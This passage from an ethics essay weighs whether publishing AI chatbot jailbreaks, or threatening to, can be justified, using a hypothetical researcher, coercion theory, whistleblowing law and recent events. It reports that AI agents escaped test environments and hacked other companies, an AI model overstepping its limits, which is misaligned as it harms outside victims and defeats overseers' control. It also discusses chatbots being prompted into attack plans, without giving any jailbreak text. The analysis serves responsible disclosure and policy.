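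The dangerous details should stay secret, as they largely did in the GAO's test for Senator Hassan. In April 2026 its investigators tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, assigning each at random to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators obtained feasible plans within 12 hours. They had a bomb squad commander check the instructions, removed sensitive results from the report and shared their findings with the companies that asked. All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the test.

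The GAO tested each chatbot only once, so it can't say how often each one fails, and ABC News mentions no baseline. The GAO also didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan. This makes misuse harder, but it spares the company with the worst chatbot embarrassment and keeps customers from choosing a safer product. Since all four chatbots produced a plan, naming them beside a redacted summary would probably have given attackers little help.

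Finally, nobody should create a new dangerous ability just to alarm an audience. NCITE didn't need to, because by its count people can already download more than 5,000 abliterated models. The altered model in the 2023 influenza exercise is a harder case. The researchers made it to learn what others could do with a model whose parameters were public. That was a reasonable question, but they could have studied it with a less dangerous subject than a pandemic virus.

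Honesty also has practical advantages. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay on how to talk to the public after alarming events, warns that speakers who overstate their certainty give people an easy excuse to dismiss them. A legislator who sees a model give a dangerous answer, and later learns that a search engine would have given the same one, may not come to the next demonstration.

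### Should evaluators provoke a contained warning event?

Some people concerned about AI have suggested that safety tests could give legislators the shock they seem to need. Evaluators would draw out a model's most dangerous behaviour under controlled conditions, to warn the world before a disaster happens. Under the proposal, they should do this only if legislators are not already convinced, and they should not make the model more capable. They would look for abilities it already has, which clever prompting can sometimes reveal.

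If a model already has the ability, looking for it is ordinary safety testing, and evaluators should report what they find whether or not it frightens anyone. The proposal adds something only when evaluators go beyond what they need to measure the risk in order to get a more frightening result. They would then be choosing tests for the effect on the audience. The blackmail figure has the same problem, but more is at stake here.

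A contained event would also probably not work as well as a real one. The July bill followed an incident outside anyone's control, whereas a sceptic could say of a contained event that the containment had worked. Some advocates would therefore demonstrate to particular world leaders how AI could be used against them. CivAI's imitation of Lowenthal was a mild version of this, and he had consented. Doing the same to an official who had not consented would be intimidation, and frightening officials does not necessarily make them well informed.

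Containment might also fail. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. Evaluators who provoke dangerous behaviour to impress Congress would expose strangers to that risk, and the benefit so far has been mostly statements and invitations. They would do better to agree with regulators in advance on how to report alarming results, so that when a routine test produces one, officials see it within days, along with a full description of the test setup.

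## Is it wrong to put bystanders at risk to force a company to act?

Threatening to publish a flaw usually does not wrong a company that has neglected to fix it. Publishing a working jailbreak so that the danger forces the company to act is much harder to justify, because most of the people it endangers have done nothing wrong and never agreed to the risk.

Suppose a researcher called Ruth finds a jailbreak that gets a company's chatbot to help people break into home security cameras. Most owners of the cameras have never used the chatbot. Ruth reports the jailbreak privately, and the company confirms that it works but does nothing for four months. She then writes, "Fix this in 90 days or I publish." If the deadline passes, she could publish a redacted version, stating only that the jailbreak exists, which cameras are at risk and how often the chatbot helped in her tests. Or she could publish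 the full text of the jailbreak, which anyone could copy.

### Is the deadline coercive?

Most recent philosophical work on coercion builds on an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out his conditions. Put simply, one person coerces another if:

- she wants to keep him from doing something
- she tells him that if he does it, she will bring about a consequence that makes doing it worse for him than not doing it
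- he believes her
- he does not do it, partly to avoid that consequence.

Ruth wants the company to fix the flaw. If it does so to avoid the publicity, she has coerced it in Nozick's sense. If it ignores her, she has only tried to coerce it. She also hasn't coerced it if it had already scheduled the repair. Some of the vendors that met Project Zero's deadlines would presumably have fixed their flaws anyway, so Project Zero didn't coerce them.

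Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. In one of his examples, an employer tells his workers that he will close the business if they vote for a union. He is warning them if he would close it anyway because it could no longer make money, but threatening them if he has decided to close it partly to discourage them from voting for the union.

Ruth's email could be notice of a decision or a threat, depending on why she plans to publish. It is notice if she would publish any flaw that stayed open this long because camera owners ought to know about it, and a threat if she chose publication because the company would hate it. Many finders probably have both reasons.

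Project Zero's new policy of publishing on a fixed date is closer to a warning than Ruth's email is, because a vendor can't prevent publication by complying. The vendor is still under pressure, because publication does more damage if there is no patch.

Alan Wertheimer proposed a stricter test in *Coercion* (1987), based on what the target has a right to. He asked whether carrying out the threat would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, and whether the target has any reasonable choice but to give in.

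By this test, threatening to publish the redacted version probably isn't coercive. The publicity would leave the company worse off than it is now, but not worse off than it ought to be, because a company has no right to keep people ignorant of a danger it knows about and won't fix.

Nozick's account is less favourable to Ruth. When what normally happens differs from what ought to happen, he measures a threat against whichever of the two the target would prefer. If researchers normally keep quiet, the company would prefer silence, and publication would leave it worse off than silence would.

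The answer also depends on who receives the deadline. An overworked volunteer who maintains free software may not have neglected anything. Threatening him with bad publicity for missing a deadline he could not have met is unfair and probably won't get the flaw fixed.

### Does the threat wrong the company?

Few philosophers think coercion is always wrong. Kant defended using it to stop people from violating the rights of others, which could describe pressure on a company that knowingly endangers camera owners. But he meant coercion by the state, and Aquinas wrote that private people should leave coercion to public authorities, except for milder kinds within a household.

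The company could therefore object that nobody appointed Ruth to enforce anything. This is a weak objection to the redacted version, since people don't need official authority to tell the truth about a dangerous product. It is a stronger objection to publishing the full text, because few people would want private citizens to decide for themselves when to endanger the public to punish a company.

In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017), the philosopher Stephen White argues that coercive threats are wrong because they shift responsibility. On his account, a mugger who says "your money or your life" makes it your job to ensure that he doesn't shoot you, when that was his own responsibility. By contrast, a friend who warns you that Ralph punches anyone who mentions his nose leaves you less free to talk about noses, but hasn't wronged you.

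White also considers a mugger who threatens to shoot a stranger unless you pay. This wrongs you as well as the stranger, because you now have to answer for what the mugger does. A threat to publish the full jailbreak is similar, since Ruth would be making the company answer for whether she endangers the camera owners. But the company already had a duty to protect those people from its own product, whereas you had no such duty to the stranger. The company therefore has a much weaker complaint than you do, though it could fairly say that Ruth is responsible for her own choices.

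Ruth might be bluffing when she threatens to publish the full text. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way. White thinks that people who give in to a bluff have much the same complaint as people who give in to a real threat.

The bluff would be much safer for camera owners than actual publication. In one of White's examples, a friend is tempted to cheat on his wife, and you threaten to cheat on yours if he does, though you don't intend to. White thinks this may be permissible because your friend ought to be faithful anyway, but only after you have tried less objectionable ways to dissuade him. The company likewise ought to fix the flaw anyway, but Ruth has a less objectionable threat. She can threaten to publish the redacted version, and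 actually do so if the company still refuses to fix the flaw.

### Is it blackmail?

The company might call Ruth's email blackmail. *Blackmail* (Berman 2011) defines moral blackmail as a wrongful threat to do something that is itself permissible. In the usual example, a man threatens to tell a woman about her husband's affair unless the husband pays him. Telling her may be permissible, so it is puzzling that threatening to tell her is wrong. The same puzzle applies to Ruth, because she is free to publish the redacted version.

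One explanation, which the legal scholar James Lindgren gave in 1984, is that a blackmailer bargains with someone else's chips. The wife has an interest in knowing about the affair, and the blackmailer sells that interest for his own gain. Berman objects that Lindgren never explained why this is wrong. But the idea fits disclosure well, because the camera owners have the strongest interest in the flaw. Ruth uses their leverage for their benefit if she demands a repair, but for her own if she demands money for her silence.

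Berman himself argues that the demand is evidence of what the blackmailer believes. A person who knows that a disclosure will hurt someone should think seriously about whether it is right. The blackmailer is threatening to do wrong if he thinks he shouldn't tell the wife, and offering to do wrong for money if he thinks he should. Either way, his willingness to let a payment settle the matter suggests he hasn't thought about it seriously.

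Ruth would be in the same position if she asked for $50,000 to stay quiet about an open flaw. She avoids this by demanding a repair, because she can consistently believe that camera owners need a warning while the flaw is open and need one much less once it is fixed. White similarly thinks that threatening to expose an affair is generally less objectionable when the demand is for a confession than when it is for money, because a person who demands a confession may still be deciding conscientiously whether the spouse ought to know.

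The answer therefore depends on whether the demand is related to the reason for publishing. Abdelhamid Naceri, who published the Windows zero-days, said he had asked only to be allowed to stay in Germany. That request had no bearing on whether Windows users needed to know about a flaw.

It is harder to judge a finder who demands a bounty that the company promised but never paid. Berman discusses a similar case in which a crime victim threatens to report the offender unless he compensates her. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of model laws in the United States, gives her a defence if she honestly claims the money as restitution. Berman considers the moral question hard, since the victim's silence might leave the public exposed to a criminal. A finder can avoid this difficulty by keeping the pursuit of payment separate from the decision to publish.

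Even if Ruth is acting in the public interest, she has no good reason to promise the company permanent silence. She can reasonably offer to wait until it has fixed the flaw. But if burglars have already used the jailbreak, the owners of the cameras they broke into may want to know how it happened, and a repair does not help them.

### Does it matter whether the risk is a means or a side effect?

The camera owners aren't the people Ruth is trying to coerce, so showing that she treats the company fairly does not show that she treats them fairly. The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about actions that have both a good and a bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Aquinas and quotes a traditional version, under which such an action is permissible only if:

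- the action is good in itself, or at least neutral
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one
- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one
- there is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it with two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target and foresees that some civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think only the second acts wrongly, because his plan depends on killing civilians.

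When Ruth publishes the redacted version, she puts pressure on the company by giving customers and journalists evidence of the flaw. Some attackers may also learn that it is worth looking for a jailbreak, but the pressure doesn't depend on them, so any risk to camera owners is a side effect.

Suppose she publishes the full text to force the company to fix the flaw before burglars can use it. This is pressure by risk, and it works by exposing the camera owners to danger. If they were safe, most of the extra pressure from publishing the full text would disappear.

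Someone who publishes a jailbreak in full isn't always using the danger to bystanders to pressure the company. If the company denied that the jailbreak existed, Ruth might publish the text only as proof, as some researchers did with software flaws in the 1990s, and the danger would again be a side effect. But many defenders of double effect also require people to minimise the harm they foresee. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm. For Ruth, this would mean showing the text to an independent expert or a regulator first, even if that puts less pressure on the company.

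### What if the publisher hopes nobody will attack?

Ruth could reply that she doesn't intend any harm, because she only needs the company to fear break-ins and would be delighted if none happened.

But the second pilot could give a similar reply. He needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead, and he would be just as happy if they came back to life after the war. McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that if people intend only what their plans strictly require, the traditional doctrine permits almost anything.

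Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, proposed a version that avoids this problem. He distinguished between harming people by deliberately involving them in a plan that depends on their involvement, and harming people whose involvement is no part of the plan. An action can be of the first kind even if the harm itself isn't useful. Quinn thought actions of this kind were harder to justify because whoever takes them not only harms the victims but also presumes that they are available for someone else's purposes.

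By this standard, Ruth's hope that nobody attacks doesn't remove the objection to full publication. She has deliberately put camera owners in danger because their danger is useful to her. Quinn thought this could be permissible, but that it required a larger benefit than causing the same harm as a side effect.

Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues that Quinn's version would also wrongly forbid some apparently permissible actions, because people can do them for exactly the reasons Quinn objected to. For example, suppose Ruth publishes the redacted version while secretly hoping it will inspire a few attackers and frighten the company. Her hope is unpleasant, but it seems odd that the same announcement would be permissible from a researcher who didn't share it. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* acknowledges strong criticism of the general idea that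 intentions affect what is permissible.

People's judgements about intention also seem to be biased. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. A company's supporters may therefore say that Ruth wanted the attacks, while her admirers call them an unfortunate side effect.

It is usually better to ask whether the pressure on the company depends on the danger to camera owners than to ask what the publisher feels. She isn't using the owners if the company would face the same pressure without that danger, whatever she secretly hopes. But if most of the pressure would disappear, she is relying on the danger, even if she is sorry about it.

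### Are the attackers solely responsible?

Ruth could also argue that if a burglar breaks into someone's camera, the burglar is to blame. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of this view in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that when someone makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit a situation that another person created, we normally say the person who exploited it caused the harm.

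But Hart and Honoré accepted that a person can sometimes be responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable for jewellery stolen from a house he had left unlocked while he fetched wallpaper. The thief acted freely, but the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Joel Feinberg, a later critic of Hart and Honoré, argued that the more predictable someone's choice is, the less it relieves others of responsibility for prompting it.

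Feinberg's point counts especially strongly against pressure by risk, which works only if attacks are likely. Ruth can't tell the company to act at once because burglars will use the jailbreak, then tell the owners that she couldn't have been expected to foresee the burglars. The argument would also excuse the company, which could equally say that its chatbot never broke into anybody's camera.

An attacker's responsibility for a harm doesn't remove everyone else's. White makes this point about the mugger who threatens a stranger. The mugger would be mainly to blame for the shooting, but people could still criticise you for refusing to hand over a little money. Likewise, a burglar who uses Ruth's text is most to blame, but Ruth and the company are each partly to blame too.

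She is much less responsible for attacks if she publishes the redacted version, because an attacker who reads it still has to find a jailbreak, which may take skill and weeks of work. An attacker with the full text only has to copy the jailbreak.

### May anyone impose a risk on people without asking them?

Everyone imposes some risk on other people without their consent, for example by driving to work. The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that we judge such risks by whether they are roughly mutual. Drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, so they have no complaint about ordinary driving. But someone who imposes an unusually large risk on others should compensate anyone it injures. Ruth would expose camera owners to a danger that they don't impose on her, and she almost certainly couldn't compensate them.

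The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This principle is the best defence of publishing technical details after a deadline. Camera owners may be slightly less safe when Project Zero publishes one unpatched flaw, but over the years they benefit from hundreds of repairs that vendors made because they expected publication. Owners might reasonably accept that bargain if offered it.

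Ruth can't rely on this argument as easily. Project Zero has a published policy, applies it to every vendor and gives extra time only when its rules allow it. Ruth would be deciding alone, in a single case, how much danger other people should accept. A faster repair might benefit camera owners as a group, but it wouldn't help those whose cameras burglars broke into on the first night. The owners' lack of consent is a reason to want the group's gains to exceed the harm by a wide margin, though whether they would is a separate calculation.

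The redacted version fits Hansson's standard better because it adds little risk and gives the people who bear that risk a warning they can use. Ruth can't ask every owner for permission, but she can tell the cameras' manufacturer before she publishes anything, so that it has a chance to protect the owners.

### Does it count as defending people?

Ruth might see herself as defending camera owners against the company. Philosophers who write about self-defence usually ask who is liable to harm, whether the harm is necessary and whether it is proportionate. In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan argued that people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat become liable to defensive harm, meaning they lose their right not to suffer it.

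The company knew about the jailbreak, had months to act and left other people in danger, so it can hardly complain about losing customers or answering to a regulator. But some of its employees may have argued for a repair, so Ruth should criticize the company's decisions rather than any engineers she can name.

The camera owners haven't forfeited their right not to be harmed, so Ruth can't justify endangering them as self-defence against a wrongdoer. She could justify it only as the lesser of two evils, which requires a much greater benefit than self-defence does.

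The test of necessity rules out any harm that a gentler method would avoid. Aquinas wrote that self-defence becomes unlawful if it involves more violence than necessary. After four months of private waiting and a 90-day deadline, Ruth could reasonably think it necessary to publish the redacted version. She couldn't reasonably think the same of the full text until she had published the redacted version and it had failed, and even then she could take the evidence to a regulator or another developer.

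Proportionality compares the harm done with the harm prevented, and it also matters who suffers. Preventing burglaries easily outweighs lost sales, which are a modest harm to a liable company. If Ruth publishes the full text, the harm falls on people who aren't liable, so she would have to expect to prevent far more break-ins than she caused. She has little evidence that the full text would get the flaw fixed much sooner than the redacted version.

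The trolley problem is an imperfect comparison for Ruth's choice. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, although Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the case famous, later decided otherwise. But the bystander redirects an existing danger, whereas publishing a jailbreak that few attackers have found creates more danger. The comparison would be better if burglars were already sharing the text widely, because publishing it would then add little danger, but it would also add little pressure on the company.

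### What if the company is already putting people at risk?

The company has been endangering camera owners for months without their consent, so it can seem perverse to worry about Ruth's effect on them. The company earns money from the chatbot while the owners bear the risk, and burglars may already be using the jailbreak secretly, as attackers have done with unpublished software flaws. If Ruth says nothing, she leaves the owners in a danger they don't know about.

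This is a strong argument against keeping quiet indefinitely. In a companion article with the same main title, Quinn defended the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction, which gives Ruth some reason to prefer doing too little to doing too much. But inaction can still be wrong. If a warning would take her an afternoon and might prevent dozens of break-ins, her silence is hard to defend. She would bear some responsibility for the burglaries that followed, though much less than the company.

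The owners also have a strong claim to know. They can move a camera out of the bedroom, disconnect it or buy a different one, but they can't sensibly decide whether to do so if only Ruth, the company and perhaps some burglars know about the danger. Ruth would have this reason to warn them even if she were certain that publicity would never produce a repair.

However, the owners have a claim only to information that helps them. They need to know which cameras are at risk, how serious the danger is and what to do about it, and the redacted version includes all of this. The jailbreak itself wouldn't help an ordinary owner choose where to put a camera. The company's negligence doesn't entitle Ruth to endanger the owners further, because they are the victims of that negligence. If a doctor neglected a patient, a colleague wouldn't be entitled to make the patient sicker to get the doctor's attention.

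The argument for full publication is strongest when the people at risk need the details themselves, as der Mouse did in 1994. If the camera's maker had gone out of business and volunteers were maintaining its software, the volunteers might need to know exactly what kind of attack the chatbot helped with. Ruth could tell them privately, but if she couldn't identify them all, publishing the details might be the only way to reach them. Even then, they probably wouldn't need the text that got the chatbot to describe the attack.

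Sometimes a finder can't warn people about a flaw without also revealing how to exploit it. If the chatbot helped anyone who asked, telling owners about the flaw would also tell burglars how to use it. Ruth would have to choose between leaving the owners ignorant and warning everyone at once. If she published for the owners' sake, the help to burglars would be a side effect. She could reduce it by giving the camera's manufacturer a few days' notice and including instructions that owners could follow immediately.

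## Can it be defended as whistleblowing or civil disobedience?

The arguments for whistleblowing and civil disobedience can justify telling the public that a company has ignored a dangerous flaw, sometimes in breach of a contract. They give very little support to publishing a dangerous jailbreak in full. Writers on both subjects mostly expect people to limit harm to bystanders, and the public can learn what a company did wrong without seeing the jailbreak.

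### When may an employee go public?

Richard De George, a business ethicist, proposed the conditions that most discussions of whistleblowing start from. In 1981 he used them to judge the engineers behind the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought employees may go public if:

- their company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public
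- they have told their immediate superior, who will do nothing effective about it
- they have tried the other channels inside the company, including the board.

De George thought going public was a duty only under two further conditions. As quoted in Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, the whistleblower must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. De George concluded that the Ford engineers had no such duty.

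Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this theory has too many exceptions to be right. De George treats whistleblowing as a way for people to rescue strangers without much harm to themselves, though it often ends the whistleblower's career. Many whistleblowers also reveal lies or fraud that injured nobody, and few manage to prevent the harm they warn about. One of Davis's examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly opposed the launch in January 1986, and a month later, after all seven astronauts had died, he told a presidential commission that managers had overruled the engineers.

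Davis thinks whistleblowers mainly have a duty to avoid complicity. He argues that people must speak out if their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and their own work for it will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal what they know. They don't need to show that speaking out will prevent anything. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. They argue, for instance, that Boisjoly's testimony could have helped prevent the next accident.

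More recent work is largely about government secrets. Eric Boot thinks leaking classified documents to the press is wrong without a strong enough reason, partly because officials have promised to keep them secret. He would allow a leak that serves the public interest if other channels have failed and the leaker tries to limit the harm. Candice Delmas calls such leaks "political vigilantism" because the leaker overrides the state's decision about what to keep secret. She thinks a leak can still be justified if the public ought to know the information and the leaker acts with restraint.

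### Does an outside jailbreaker count as a whistleblower?

Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who passes on information about serious wrongdoing in their own organisation in order to stop it. Ruth, the researcher who found the home camera jailbreak, shares that aim but doesn't belong to the company.

This makes her easier to defend in one way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that people often think whistleblowing needs justifying, usually because employees owe their employer loyalty or have promised to keep its secrets. Ruth has promised nothing beyond the chatbot's terms of use. But an employee may know that managers rejected a repair to save money, or that one is due next week, while Ruth knows only that the jailbreak still works.

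An outside researcher can meet most of De George's conditions for whistleblowing in a modified form. She has no superior to report to, but she can write to the company, then to its board or a regulator. Her evidence may be better than an employee's, because an independent expert can rerun a jailbreak. Whether the harm is serious enough to meet his conditions depends on the flaw.

The hardest condition to meet is strong evidence that publication will prevent the harm. When testers published flaws in xAI's and Microsoft's AI systems, the companies filtered some requests, but others still worked. But De George required this evidence only for a duty to speak, so Ruth may be permitted to speak without it.

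Davis's theory gives Ruth no duty to speak, because she does no work for the company, but it may give one to a tester under contract. Suppose a company advertises that outside experts have tested its chatbot but ignores the jailbreak they found. The experts' work is then helping to mislead customers. If a contractor counts as a member of the organisation, Davis's theory implies that the experts should say so, even if they signed an NDA.

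These theories apply much less well to publishing the jailbreak itself. Whistleblowers reveal what an organisation has done. In Ruth's case, the company knew about a danger and left people exposed to it, which she can prove with the dates of her reports, the company's replies and redacted test results. The text of the jailbreak adds almost nothing to that proof, and it gives burglars a tool. Boot and Delmas both expect leakers to hold back what would do needless harm. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, gave them to journalists and let them choose what to publish.

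### What do employees risk?

Employees have more to lose than outsiders. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

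Some employees resign before they criticize their company in public. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Fortune (2026) reports that he had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he said both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Readers can't check a general accusation like this the way experts can check a jailbreak, but it also contains nothing that attackers could use.

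### What does the law protect?

American law protects some AI employees who report dangers to the authorities, but it mostly doesn't protect people who publish those dangers. The main state law is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a leading developer can report a breach of the law, including a false public statement about the company's most serious risks. Employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents can also report a danger even when nobody has broken the law.

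The danger has to meet the legal definition of a "catastrophic risk", which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

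Suppose an employee learns that managers are ignoring Ruth's camera jailbreak. The jailbreak probably doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, because the harm is too small and a human burglar is directing the chatbot. LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. If the jailbreak instead gave expert help with a chemical weapon, an employee in the right job could report it.

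SB 53 protects that employee when they report to a manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, California's attorney general or a federal authority. It also stops companies from using contracts to prevent such reports, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. But LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even in an emergency, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The attorney general also has no clear power to act if the company hasn't broken the law.

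The penalties are small too. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, though the employee can also sue for damages. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside testers. A California Assembly analysis lists removing contractors from these protections among the changes to the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

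Congress has considered several broader proposals, including the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, a much lower bar than California's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill also covers "AI security vulnerabilities", but the term refers to lapses that could let somebody steal AI technology, not to jailbreaks.

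In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper (2026). None of these had become law by August, and Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

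Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals are good but leave important gaps. The proposals would make an NDA unenforceable against a whistleblower, but they wouldn't punish a company for imposing one, so an employee who doesn't know the law may still keep quiet. They don't clearly stop a company from taking back an employee's shares. They also don't cover unpaid researchers, and a company can cut off these researchers' access to a model when they find something inconvenient. Even if all the proposals passed, Ruth would have no more protection than she has now.

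The European Union's whistleblower directive, which also applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act, can protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. It covers contractors as well as employees, but only for information they learned through their work, so it probably wouldn't protect a hobbyist who found a jailbreak at home.

### Is it civil disobedience?

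In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. The protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show their respect for the law by accepting the penalty. Rawls thought they should normally try ordinary political appeals first. He wrote that civil disobedience may warn and admonish, but "it is not itself a threat".

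Ruth's ultimatum, "Fix this in 90 days or I publish," doesn't fit that description. She isn't appealing to anyone's sense of justice if she expects the company to act only because it fears bad publicity. She is also addressing a company, while Rawls was writing about citizens who want their government to change its laws or policies. She would come closer to his idea if she published her redacted findings under her own name and argued that the law should require companies to fix such flaws.

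Rawls objected to threats because he thought citizens of a fairly just democracy should persuade one another. The objection is weaker when the target is a company, because nobody elected its managers and so pressure from customers doesn't override anyone's vote. But the owners of the cameras are Ruth's fellow citizens, and if she publishes the full text, she puts them in danger without trying to persuade them of anything.

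Kimberley Brownlee's account in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) is more permissive. She thinks civil disobedience must be a constrained attempt to communicate a sincere conviction, and that people who engage in it shouldn't try to evade responsibility. She accepts that some pressure may be necessary to get powerful people to listen. A deadline followed by a redacted announcement could qualify as civil disobedience, especially if Ruth offers to discuss the evidence and the repair. If Ruth posts the working jailbreak at midnight, the company has no time to listen before it has to act.

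Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which may be secret, evasive or even forceful, as a response to serious injustice. A 1971 break-in at an FBI office in Pennsylvania fits her account. Activists stole files and sent them to newspapers, exposing the FBI's spying on political groups. Most of the burglars kept their identities secret until 2014, and they never stood trial. But Delmas still expects people to respect others' basic interests, and the burglars did not endanger bystanders to pressure the FBI.

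### Terms of service, anonymity and penalties

Most jailbreakers break a company's terms of service, which usually isn't a crime. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors that breaking such terms isn't enough by itself to justify charges under the main federal hacking law. Rawls's definition of civil disobedience requires breaking the law, so someone who only breaks a contract doesn't meet it. That leaves Ruth with less to justify. Brownlee and Delmas also write mainly about breaking laws, though their arguments could reasonably extend to private rules that protect a powerful company from criticism.

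Anonymity is a bigger problem for Rawls, who wanted protesters to act openly. The anonymous tester who published Grok 4's failures would not meet his standard. Brownlee might be more sympathetic, since the tester later talked to xAI's safety staff, but someone who hides permanently is evading responsibility. Delmas can accept anonymity if the person has good reason to fear retaliation. But anonymity still makes a finder's motives harder to check. For months, nobody outside Microsoft could easily tell that Nightmare Eclipse was a former employee disputing his dismissal.

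Rawls wanted protesters to accept punishment because doing so shows respect for a legal system they share with everyone else. This reason hardly applies to being banned from using a chatbot, since the company wrote the rule, enforces it and is the target of the criticism. Ruth can contest a ban without showing contempt for the law. An employee who breaks an NDA can also reasonably fight the resulting lawsuit, particularly if the NDA kept a danger to the public secret.

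Accepting a penalty doesn't make up for endangering other people. In February 2025, San Francisco police arrested members of the protest group Stop AI who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office. The protesters took most of the risk themselves. If Ruth publishes a working jailbreak, going willingly to court won't make the camera owners any safer.

### Have open letters worked any better?

De George and Rawls both expect people to try gentler methods first. Two campaigns in 2026 pressured AI companies or the government without revealing anything hazardous.

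On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

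The signatories had good timing, because OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its escaped AI agents had hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later said the company might have to pace development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman backed him. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

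The letter may have made it easier for the executives to say this, but the hacking incident is at least as likely an explanation. The government hasn't passed such a law, and David Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture".

The other campaign was more hostile. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while racing to build AI that improves itself. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and asks people to reject the company's attempt to amass power, but doesn't call for any particular change. The signatories listed in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) include Nobel laureates and the physicist turned entrepreneur known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster.

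The organisers released the statement the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion, the most of any company in history. Over 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the organisation behind it. There is no sign so far that the statement changed Anthropic's behaviour or put investors off.

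The open letters asked for far more than a repair, so even if they failed, that doesn't show an activist needs something more forceful to get a flaw fixed. Publishing a jailbreak might get that jailbreak blocked, but it's hard to see how it would make a company stop racing its competitors. For a narrow demand, a better comparison is someone like Shane Jones, who withheld his method and still got some of Microsoft's images blocked.

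Ruth would struggle to find 1,000 people to sign a letter about cameras, but a few security experts who had seen the evidence would be enough to make the company's denial implausible. De George would have her try the board, and Rawls would not require her to try every possible appeal if earlier ones had plainly failed.

### How far does the defence reach?

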